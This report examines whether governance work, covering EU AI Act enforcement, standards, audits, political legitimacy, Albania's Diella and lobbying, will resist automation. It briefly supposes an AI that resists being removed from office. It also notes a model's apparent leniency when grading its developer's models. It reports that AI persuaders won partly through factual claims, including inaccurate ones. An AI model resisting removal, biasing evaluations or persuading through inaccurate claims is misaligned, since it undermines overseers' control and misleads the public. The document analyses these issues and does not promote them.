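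Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the European Commission's AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient.

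A model could draft such a request and search the reply for contradictions. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to answer truthfully, and that threat depends on the Commission's legal authority. This is a good reason to think that enforcement will continue to need a public body with legal powers, but it is much weaker evidence about how many analysts that body will need.

### A European standard, from draft to legal effect

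A technical standard turns a broad legal duty into specific steps. A company that follows a harmonised standard under the AI Act is presumed to have met the corresponding duty. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee. Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, writes that hundreds of experts are involved.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, partly because the standards were late. The first standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286, on how the developers of these systems manage quality.

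| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A faster procedure, with an enquiry on the draft due within weeks | CEN and CENELEC |
| 12 July 2026 | Adoption | CEN and CENELEC |
| 14 October 2026 | Legal effect, after the Commission published its decision | European Commission |

Between the two 2026 dates given by Digital Policy Alert, the Commission had to decide whether the standard accurately reflected the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this review as substantive. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that companies following EN 18286 are now presumed to comply with Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management.

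A language model could have written a first draft of EN 18286 in an afternoon. How much time this would have saved depends on what delayed the standards. Smith blames several things, including the complexity of the standards, a shortage of resources, and requirements that international standards had not covered. AI could help with all of these. But he also blames the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

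The faster procedure saved time mainly by cutting back on consensus-building. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft could skip its final vote if the enquiry went well, with comments held for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts, which suggests that writing also contributed to the delay. Several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

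A committee can lose authority if outsiders doubt how it reached agreement. Questions about the committee's transparency and range of experts led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in November. Better drafting would not have resolved a complaint about the committee's membership.

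The EU can still change how long consensus takes. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, which is still far longer than anyone needs to write the text. The delegates who negotiate a standard are therefore harder to replace than the staff who draft their comments, and a delegate with a good model may need fewer staff.

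### Who may sign an audit

Audits raise a similar question, because running the tests and vouching for the results are different jobs. Legislators working on audit measures, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 in 2026, have to decide who may sign an audit. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law.

As with the citizenship rule for US federal jobs, this would reserve only the signature. An enrolled auditor could let a model design the tests, run them and write the report. If the penalties for a careless signature were light, one auditor could sign hundreds of these audits a year. Serious penalties would give auditors more reason to check the results or pay someone else to check them.

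Legislators may also need rules about which models an auditor can use. GPT-5's apparent leniency towards OpenAI's models suggests that an audit might not be independent if the developer's own model does the grading, even if the person who signs the audit has no connection to the developer. Anthropic gave a similar reason for handing Petri to Meridian Labs. It wanted people to see the results as neutral and credible, which they might not if an AI company controlled the tool.

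### A ranking of safety fields

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a 2026 forum post, ranks technical governance seventh of ten fields. Its author, who is moving into AI safety, scored each field out of five on two factors: how easily people can verify its results, and how much AI companies gain from automating it. Technical governance scored 3 on the first factor and 2 on the second, while evaluations, which ranked sixth, scored 2 and 4. Scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check, came first. The most theoretical kinds of alignment research came last.

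The ranking somewhat supports the claim that governance resists automation better than research, since most experimental alignment fields come before technical governance. But the author calls it rough and hand-wavy, and the technical governance category covers work as different as forecasting and verifying how companies run their models. The author raised the category's feedback score to 3 because parts of it, such as tracking hardware, have very clear results. Wehner's forecast also differs from the ranking on evaluations, as Wehner expects tests for dangerous capabilities to speed up before any other area of safety research. The difference may be partly because such tests are easier to check than tests of a model's values, a distinction the forum author also draws.

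The low incentive score is based on the idea that AI companies won't automate work that helps others regulate them. Petri is a counterexample, because Anthropic built it for its own research and a government institute now uses it. Companies need evaluations to develop their products, so regulators can use some automated tools that companies built for themselves. The argument is stronger for devices that would reveal a company's undeclared training runs, because few companies have a reason to develop such devices.

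One commenter expects AI to automate all these fields at about the same time, once models can do broad exploratory research. If so, which field is automated first hardly matters to someone choosing a career. The author still leans towards technical governance, evaluations and building new organisations as "safer bets". Evaluation work looks like a poor bet if the job is writing scenarios and reading transcripts, since Petri and Bloom already do much of both, but a better one if the job is getting inspectors access to a company's systems or persuading a standards committee to accept a test.

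## Legitimacy and accountability as reasons to keep decisions with people

A model can draft an AI law, but the text binds nobody until a legislature passes it. Many people think this step should stay with humans however capable models become, because political decisions need legitimacy. This argument is the best support for premise 2, that governance work will resist automation for longer than technical safety research, because it would apply even if a model gave perfect advice.

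### The argument step by step

1. Political decisions bind people who disagree with them.
2. Decisions like that should come from someone whom citizens have authorised, and whom they can question, punish or remove.
3. Nobody can hold an AI to account in this way.
4. So people must make political decisions.

Politics differs from research because political decisions bind people who oppose them. A developer that lobbied against SB-53 still has to publish its safety protocols, whereas someone who distrusts an alignment paper can ignore it.

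German constitutional law is unusually precise about how state power must be authorised. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) explains that the state needs a statute before it can interfere with anyone's freedom or property, and that the official who acts must owe their job to a government that Parliament put in office. Someone who receives a fine can therefore trace both the rule and the official back to an election. Private bodies can exercise public powers only with a specific justification, such as superior expertise. A government that wanted to delegate decisions to an AI might try to use the same exception.

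The argument for keeping decisions with people is most convincing on accountability, though some parts of accountability support it more than others. A minister who ignores a warning about a dangerous model can face a parliamentary committee, lose her job or, in an extreme case, go to prison. A model can also answer the committee's questions, though its explanation may not match what produced the decision, and its operator can switch it off. But it has no career or liberty to lose, so it's hard to see what punishing it would mean.

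### What people should accept and what they do accept

Legitimacy can be a moral standard, meaning that people have good reason to accept a decision, or a fact about public opinion, meaning that they do accept it. Writers on AI often blur these senses, although the two can differ. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy behind it.

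Public opinion matters more than the moral argument for predicting which work stays with people. Governments may hand decisions to AI if voters don't care, even if the moral argument for keeping those decisions with people is sound. Human ministers will keep their jobs if voters insist on it, even if that argument fails.

Political scientists further divide legitimacy into input legitimacy (whether citizens have a say), throughput legitimacy (whether the process is fair and open) and output legitimacy (whether the results are good). An experiment by Engel and colleagues suggests that people may value a say mainly for the results it brings. Participants earned money at a tedious task and paid 30% of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. They were willing to give up more of their income for rules that gave them more influence over the choice. But most expected other people to favour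 organisations that they also found acceptable, and the researchers concluded that participants wanted influence in order to send the money where they wanted. If voters see elections the same way, their attachment to human politicians could weaken once an AI delivered results they liked.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within the system.

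Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. This is efficient, but the workers can't find anything without the software. He fears that the same could happen with public decisions, with each new system justified by its results until nobody can follow how they all work together. He thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose. For example, someone selected for investigation by a tax algorithm should be able to examine and criticise the factors it relied on.

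Danaher still opposes blocking such systems altogether. A tax algorithm can find evasion that overworked staff would miss, and a carefully built one might avoid some human prejudices, though it could also copy them. He sees a trade-off between these benefits and the loss of human understanding.

Seth Lazar, another philosopher, thinks the public as a whole is owed an explanation. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) bases this on duties to the political community, separate from any right an individual may have. For example, an agency could explain to one claimant why it refused her benefits while leaving the public unable to judge whether the system was acting within its authority. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the standard as demanding, since those who govern with AI must show that its training data are appropriate, that its process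 is robust, and that it reaches the right decisions for the right reasons. Lazar also warns that software concentrates power. A prejudiced model used by every office affects far more cases than a single prejudiced official does.

Human decisions can be opaque too. A governor may veto a bill for reasons he never admits, and the veto is still valid. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) raises a different objection to Danaher. It argues that secrecy makes human rule illegitimate because it leads rulers to breach their obligations to the public, and that an algorithm doesn't seem to have such obligations. On this view, standards designed for human rulers apply to algorithms with less force. This may be true, but officials who install an algorithm still owe the public an explanation.

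### An AI that voters could remove

Defenders of AI rule can also try to meet the demand for accountability. Suppose a country amended its constitution and held a referendum on letting a particular AI system set its AI safety rules for four years, with voters free to remove the system at any time. Voters would then have authorised the system and could dismiss it, which is more control than they have over most central bankers. Cavaliere and Romeo, in *From Poisons to Antidotes*, likewise argue that decision-making by algorithm can be compatible with democracy under the right conditions.

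A referendum would leave some difficult problems unsolved. The developer might update the model a month later, and a vote for one version doesn't obviously authorise the next. The law could freeze the approved version, but then nobody could fix its faults without another vote.

Voters would also be choosing a set of values, perhaps without knowing it. Engel describes a test of four language models on three moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of them, Claude was very reluctant to intervene, while the other three models were quite willing. Whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions would hold much of the power that the AI appeared to have.

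Politicians behave better partly because they want to keep their jobs. The threat of removal wouldn't influence an AI that didn't care about it, and an AI that cared a great deal might resist being removed. Removing an AI would also do little good if officials no longer knew how to govern without it.

These are good reasons not to hold the referendum soon, but they don't show that an elected AI could never be legitimate. Voters could therefore change the requirement for human decision-makers, and how long it lasts depends on whether they want to.

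### What surveys and experiments have found

Starke and Lünich (2020) tested attitudes to AI in politics in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*. They asked 572 people on a German volunteer panel to read about the European Union's annual budget. Everyone saw the same budget, but the text attributed it to politicians, to an AI acting alone, or to an AI whose proposals politicians then passed.

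A later study, *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. The sample matched the German population in age, gender and education. In one version of the text an AI proposed the sites, and in the other a citizens' council did, with human officials giving final approval in both.

The table shows how each arrangement with AI compared with the one without it, on five-point scales.

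| What people rated | EU budget, AI alone | EU budget, AI proposes and politicians pass | Wind turbines, AI proposes and officials approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Fairness of the process | −0.35 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Chance of achieving the goals | −0.22 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

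People clearly preferred politicians to an AI acting alone, but the effects were modest. The largest effect was on ratings of whether citizens had a say. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, so whether politicians or the AI decided explains only about 6% of the variation in those ratings. Politicians also scored low on this measure, with the existing EU process rated 1.9 out of 5. Starke and Lünich had expected people to think AI would be better at achieving the budget's goals, but found the opposite.

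The AI's disadvantage in the wind turbine study may have come largely from comparing it with a citizens' council, which gives residents a visible role that ordinary planning procedures often don't. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might have been smaller if they had compared the AI with those procedures. On the other three measures, their results are consistent with a gap of up to about 0.17 points, so any preference for the human arrangement was probably small.

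Half the participants in the wind turbine study also read a German minister's warning that energy had become a weapon. The warning made no detectable difference to how they rated the AI. This is mild evidence against the idea that a crisis would make voters more willing to accept AI decisions, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine was in the news and may already have worried everyone in the study.

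General surveys show more opposition to AI, but also sizeable minorities in favour of it. Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 survey in which 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which about 15% supported using AI in political decisions. The surveys covered different places and used different questions, so they don't show that support fell. In many European countries, a party with a quarter of the vote can join a government, although few of these respondents would choose a party on this issue alone.

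Other evidence is mixed. Lünich and colleagues report research in which people thought automated decisions were fairer than human ones in high-stakes areas such as health and justice, and other research in which they preferred humans. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study in which fuller explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but didn't make people more willing to use the system again. AI can also help people accept decisions they oppose. Fulay's *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) found this in a study where 181 participants used a tool that showed them other people's experiences of an issue.

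The main weakness of both German experiments is their age. The researchers collected their data in April 2019 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Someone who now asks a chatbot for medical advice might be more or less comfortable with an AI that sets a budget than they were then.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister responsible for public procurement, called Diella, which had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would award all public tenders and free them completely from corruption, but the government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

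Rama defends Diella on the grounds that it will produce better results in Albanian procurement, which has a long history of scandals. He has called Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is difficult. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports his argument that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. Someone who wants to fix a tender can't bribe a chatbot, but they could approach the people who write its instructions or supply its data.

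MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Albania's opposition called the appointment of Diella, an AI, ridiculous and unconstitutional, and that procurement won't be left entirely to Diella. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, the journalist Katerina Sula (2026) called the project a smokescreen for embezzlement. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions.

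Diella, Albania's digital "minister", has the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to their use only for the website's assistant. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that she has sued the cabinet, the prime minister, a private company and the state's information agency. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to go ahead, ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports. Bisha sought redress from people and institutions that a court could order to pay, rather than from the AI.

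Rama still defended Diella in September 2026, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Diella might make the state more accountable if it published the reasons for every award, because losing bidders could then challenge them. But they would still need a human official with the power to reverse a bad award. Diella is therefore weak evidence that AI can replace a minister, and public information suggests it works more like an assistant despite its title.

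### Candidates who promised to follow an AI

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. That year Steve Endacott also stood for the British Parliament with a chatbot called AI Steve, meant to gather voters' views and turn them into positions for him to follow. Both men lost, but little-known candidates usually do, so their defeats are weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

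Neither man's plan needed a change in the law, because each was himself the legal candidate. If Miller had won, VIC would have made most of the decisions, but the people of Cheyenne would still have had a human mayor to question and vote out. Miller would have been accountable for choosing to follow VIC's recommendations, and he could have broken his promise to do so if one was foolish.

A rule that only a person may hold office would guarantee that someone can be blamed for decisions, but it would not stop an AI from making them.

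### A minister who signs what a model wrote

Ministers can hand decisions over to AI without ever promising to obey it. Suppose a minister has ten hours a week to read the papers that need her signature, and her department sends her 40. She can spend 15 minutes on each. If the department uses AI to produce 400 papers, she has 90 seconds for each one. She is still accountable for every decision she signs, but she has made very few of them in any meaningful sense.

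This may be legally sufficient. The ruling on the cancelled humanities grants, for example, made the US government answerable for ChatGPT's classifications. Such a ruling gives the injured party someone to sue, but it doesn't ensure that anyone thinks about the decision beforehand.

The public may be satisfied too. In the EU budget experiment, people rated decisions in which politicians passed an AI's proposals as almost as automated as decisions by the AI alone (4.2 versus 4.5 out of 5), yet they thought them about as fair as decisions by politicians without AI. Neither German experiment varied how carefully the humans checked the proposals, so people might still object to a signature they knew was a formality.

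Danaher doubts that human review would be a sufficient safeguard by itself, because reviewers may be unable to second-guess a system whose reasoning is too complex to follow. Engel, however, expects human supervisors to spot most of the false claims that language models produce when they help to write rules. The invented papers in South Africa's draft AI policy are a counterexample.

A legislature could push ministers to review decisions more carefully before signing them. It could require them to defend each major decision in person without a model's help, limit how many they can approve in a week, or require a record of what they changed. A minister who must answer hostile questions for an hour has a strong reason to understand what she signed, and to employ people who can explain it to her. But these rules slow decisions down, so a government that adopted AI to save time would be tempted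 to weaken them.

### Which jobs the argument protects

The argument from legitimacy and accountability applies to people whose acts have legal force: legislators, ministers, judges, heads of agencies, and officials who can impose a penalty or commit a country to a treaty. Even for them, it is a stronger reason to keep a person in the office than to have that person do the work. There are also few such jobs. The US Congress has 535 voting members but many thousands of staff.

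The need for legitimacy and accountability protects political staff from automation much less than it protects officials. Nobody elects the people who write policy memos or draft clauses, and a senator who relies on their bad work answers to voters for it. The German rule that Engel describes applies to people who exercise public power, which advisers normally don't. Lobbyists have even less claim to this protection, because they speak for clients and have no power to bind anyone.

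Danaher's argument extends to some of these jobs, because his definition of algocracy includes algorithms that collect and organise the information behind a decision. If a model chooses which three options a minister sees, it has already made part of the decision. This is a reason to have someone who can notice that a fourth option is missing. But a memo is easier to examine than the software in a warehouse. The minister can check its sources and arguments without knowing how the model produced them, as she already does with memos from human analysts. So the need for understanding supports keeping some experienced reviewers, though probably fewer than the number of people who now write the memos.

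Legitimacy is therefore a good reason for someone leaving alignment research to expect that humans will still make governance decisions, but it gives little reason to expect a secure job advising them. Something else would have to protect a junior analyst's job from automation, such as a minister wanting advice from someone she knows.

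## Trust, relationships and coalition-building

If a minister takes advice only from people she knows, an AI model can't replace those advisers, however well it writes. It may also be unable to replace a lobbyist whose calls a senator returns, or an organiser who can get six rival groups to sign one letter. But people in politics want several things from the people they know, and a reliable machine could provide some of them.

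### What a relationship does

The most obvious benefit of relationships in political work is access. A senator's chief of staff can't meet everyone who asks, so she chooses people she knows or has some reason to care about. People also share private information with those they trust. An aide might tell only one friend at an advocacy group that the senator will give up a clause if pushed.

Relationships also make promises credible and let people trade favours over time. A group might help an office prepare for a hearing in March and ask for an amendment in August. No court would enforce that bargain, but *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reviews earlier theories in which such deals hold because the parties expect to meet again or want to protect their reputations.

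A small example shows what this requires. Suppose a group gains 2 units a year from working with an office, and could gain 5 at once by breaking a promise, after which the office would never deal with it again. Let δ be the chance each year that the relationship would otherwise last another year. Keeping the promise is then worth:

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

This is more than 5 if δ is above 0.6, so the group has a reason to keep its word when it expects the relationship to last.

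Whether a group needs a human representative to get access depends on why the office grants it. In a negotiation, the office needs a counterpart that will still exist next year, remembers what it promised and has something to lose. An organisation that negotiates through an AI agent could meet those conditions, because the office would punish the organisation for a broken promise. An AI agent is harder to substitute when an aide wants to share something in confidence. The aide wants to tell someone who would also be in trouble if the story got out, and a system that logs every conversation would keep a record of what the aide said.

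### Lobbyists who sell connections

If clients pay lobbyists for their connections, a lobbyist should earn less when the people she knows lose power. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) tested this on lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator retires, a former aide's connection to him loses much of its value, but she still knows just as much about the Senate.

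"Revolving Door Lobbyists" compares lobbyists whose former boss left Congress between 1998 and 2008 with lobbyists whose former boss, in the same party and chamber, stayed. When a senator left, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year at the median. The fall came within six months and lasted. Losses were large when the senator had sat on the Finance or Appropriations committee, but undetectable when the politician had no seat on a powerful committee.

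The Senate result is based on 88 lobbyists, and it measures what clients pay, which may differ from what they get. It may also understate the value of connections, because Blanes i Vidal and colleagues counted only links to former employers. Any revenue from a lobbyist's other friendships is part of the 76% that remained.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied the whole federal lobbying industry, using a lobbyist's campaign donations to a politician as a sign of a connection. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, the lobbyists connected to him tended to start lobbying on defence too. A client who only wanted expertise would have little reason to hire them for defence work.

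Expertise still had some value. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, specialists were more likely than others to come from the opposite party, which suggests that politicians will listen to an opponent who knows the subject. But lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise. When an issue became prominent in Congress, specialists in it didn't earn more because other lobbyists started working on it too, so expertise was already fairly easy to replace before language models existed.

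Bertrand and colleagues suggest two reasons why a connected lobbyist is valuable. She may know the politician's voters unusually well, or the politician may have learned to trust her. An AI model could learn a lot about the voters from polls, local newspapers and past elections, but it would have much more trouble gaining the politician's trust. Figures on lobbyists' revenue don't show whether clients are paying for the knowledge or the trust.

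### Access for donors the office had never met

Access doesn't always depend on knowing someone. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment from the summer of 2013, in which the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen of its local members, who wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. All the members had given money to political campaigns, but only the emails to a random third of the offices called them "local campaign donors". The other emails called them "local constituents".

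| Most senior person offered, at or above this level | Constituents | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were about five times as likely to meet the member or the chief of staff, but this compares eight meetings with three. The difference in how often the two groups got any meeting at all could easily be chance. The experiment also doesn't show that access changed policy, since only nine more legislators sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups.

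The offices didn't know the visitors' names, so they were responding to a few words in an email. A model could have written those words, but it couldn't have supplied a dozen residents of the district with money to give. This kind of access requires people, but not a skilled professional with years of friendships on Capitol Hill.

### Lobbyists who lend their labour

Hall and Deardorff argue for the other theory, that lobbying is mainly a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyists. Legislators have more causes than staff time, so lobbyists give their allies research, news about how colleagues will vote, and labour such as drafting speeches. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on allies, which makes little sense if their job is to buy votes or change minds. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2009 news report that a biotechnology company's lobbyists had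 ghostwritten all or part of statements by more than a dozen members of Congress.

When a group does work that a senator's staff would have done anyway, most of the benefit can go to causes other than the one the group supports. Suppose the staff has 100 hours a week, and spends 20 on an AI safety bill and 80 on everything else. A group saves them ten hours by writing a speech that they would otherwise have written themselves. If the office divides the saved time as it divides the rest, the bill gains two hours and the senator's other causes gain eight.

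If the group instead offers an hour of its own work for every hour that her staff spend on the bill, the same 20 staff hours produce 40 hours of work. The senator may then add more staff hours, because each one achieves twice as much. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this second arrangement, which works like a matching grant.

AI could supply much of this labour, but a senator's office can use the same models itself and will mostly spend the time it saves on other things. A group that wants that time spent on its own bill still has to offer help that is tied to the bill and that the staff are willing to use.

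On this theory, trust comes largely from shared aims. An office can learn what a group wants from its reports and past testimony, and Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist. They use the theory to explain why public interest groups get meetings without giving money, which is encouraging for AI safety groups. The theory also implies that a model might be able to benefit from the reputation of the group that runs it, as a new employee does.

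Both theories are probably right about part of the job. Research and drafting may take up most of a lobbyist's hours, while connections account for more of the fee. If AI makes research and drafting cheap, clients will have less reason to pay for a lobbyist who offers nothing else. Information about how legislators will vote should be harder to replace than research, because much of it comes from people who choose whom to tell.

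### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

When a lobbyist or campaigner does need to change someone's mind, AI may already be better at it, at least in a text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

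| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI models in their own experiment, while the other rows pool all three experiments. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The coaching then let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, no individual human had an estimated effect above the AI's.

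The AI won largely by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with professional fundraisers, even though the fundraisers' firm had spent years raising money for that charity.

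### Winning an argument and being trusted

These results apply less to lobbying than to mass campaigning. Lobbyists spend most of their time with people who already agree with them. The staff they talk to also know their subject, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The participants did not know their persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom an audience already trusts.

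The AI's way of persuading people might even damage a long relationship. Its persuasiveness depended on the number of factual claims it made, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. But a legislative aide who repeats a false figure in a hearing will find out, and will remember who supplied it. A group that wants to be welcome next year would have to make fewer claims and lose some persuasiveness, or pay someone to check them.

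Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation with a human or an AI is therefore a poor substitute for years of contact, though an AI could have many more conversations.

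People seem to have a better chance with deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long conversation with a voter, often on the doorstep, asks about the voter's experiences and listens without judging. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers changed political attitudes durably. Their own human persuaders, who communicated by text, did not produce durable changes.

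Still, listening may not make conversations more persuasive. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and the AI outperformed them by 6 points. Another study that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that skilled, non-judgmental listening added nothing to persuasion by video. Meeting in person could still matter. A fair test would compare deep canvassers on the doorstep with an AI and measure attitudes a year later.

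Negotiation is a different skill, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators might do better against AI than the people they tested. A negotiator has to discover what the other side will accept and then commit her own side to it. An AI agent might work out that a senator would give up an audit requirement to keep whistleblower protection. The senator's staff would want to know whether the agent's organisation had approved the offer and whether its allies would stand by it. A written mandate could show that the organisation had approved, but whether the allies would stand by the offer depends on what they think of each other. The simulated coalitions in GPS-Bench are a poor guide to that because they changed with the wording of the prompt.

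### Who signs, and what it costs them

A coalition's influence can also come from who its members are. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* focuses on who signed it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the total above 1,200.

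The signatures on the letter mattered because they came from people who know the technology and whose employers would bear much of the burden of slowing down. A model could have written the letter and collected those signatures, but if it had invented a million supporters, nobody in Washington would have cared.

The signatories' risk is harder to judge. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Signing a letter that your employer supports takes little courage. But in a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories are anonymous, so some may still have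 expected trouble.

In 2024, by contrast, just 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the freedom to criticise their employers. The Hill reported that six signed anonymously and that the letter complained of broad confidentiality agreements. The signatories also asked for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

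Signing a letter is stronger evidence of what the signatory believes when signing is risky. Suppose, for illustration, that signing could end a career, so 10% of the employees who are worried about AI sign and only 1% of the others do. If the two groups are the same size, a signature is ten times as likely to come from a worried employee as from an unworried one. If the employer approves of the letter and the rates rise to 60% and 30%, more people sign, but a signature is only twice as likely to come from a worried employee.

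Company support has a different value, because critics can later hold the company to it. The signatories also said that no company could risk slowing down alone, so a letter from employees of only one company would not have addressed the problem. Somebody had to get rival companies to support the same text. AI can help with drafts and reminders, but an executive deciding whether to sign alongside a competitor will probably want to hear from someone whose judgement he knows.

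### What an agent could learn from the archive

People who have worked in politics for years often say they know things they couldn't write down. An AI agent given ten years of an advocacy group's emails, meeting notes and vote counts could learn a lot of what now counts as tacit knowledge. It might find that one office almost never sponsors a bill after promising to "take a close look" at it, and that another complains about every draft but always votes yes. A human lobbyist may sense such patterns without being able to explain them, and the group loses that knowledge when she leaves. The agent could track such patterns across hundreds of offices at once.

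Other knowledge is missing from the archive because someone chose to leave it out. A chief of staff may phone to avoid sending an email that could end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper. This knowledge is secret rather than tacit, since people could easily put it into words. The agent would learn it only if someone told it, and officials might tell the group less if they knew that every conversation went into a searchable record.

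Some behavior is also too rare to learn about from records. Hall and Deardorff suggest that only a lobbyist with a close, recurring relationship could estimate how readily a legislator will drop other work when someone offers help. Ten years of records might contain only a dozen such occasions for any one senator, most under different circumstances. Someone who has watched the senator work has more evidence, but could also be wrong and never find out.

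Political knowledge is therefore partly tacit, but less of it is tacit than defenders of the claim suggest. One test would be to have the group's lobbyist and an agent with access to the archive each predict which offices will sponsor a bill and which amendments they will accept. If the agent did as well as the lobbyist, her remaining advantage would be what people are willing to tell her and do for her.

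Better predictions by the agent would not remove that advantage, but other events can. The lobbyists lost 24% of their revenue when a senator they had ties to left office through an election or retirement, so a relationship can end with a senator's career even if automation does not threaten it.

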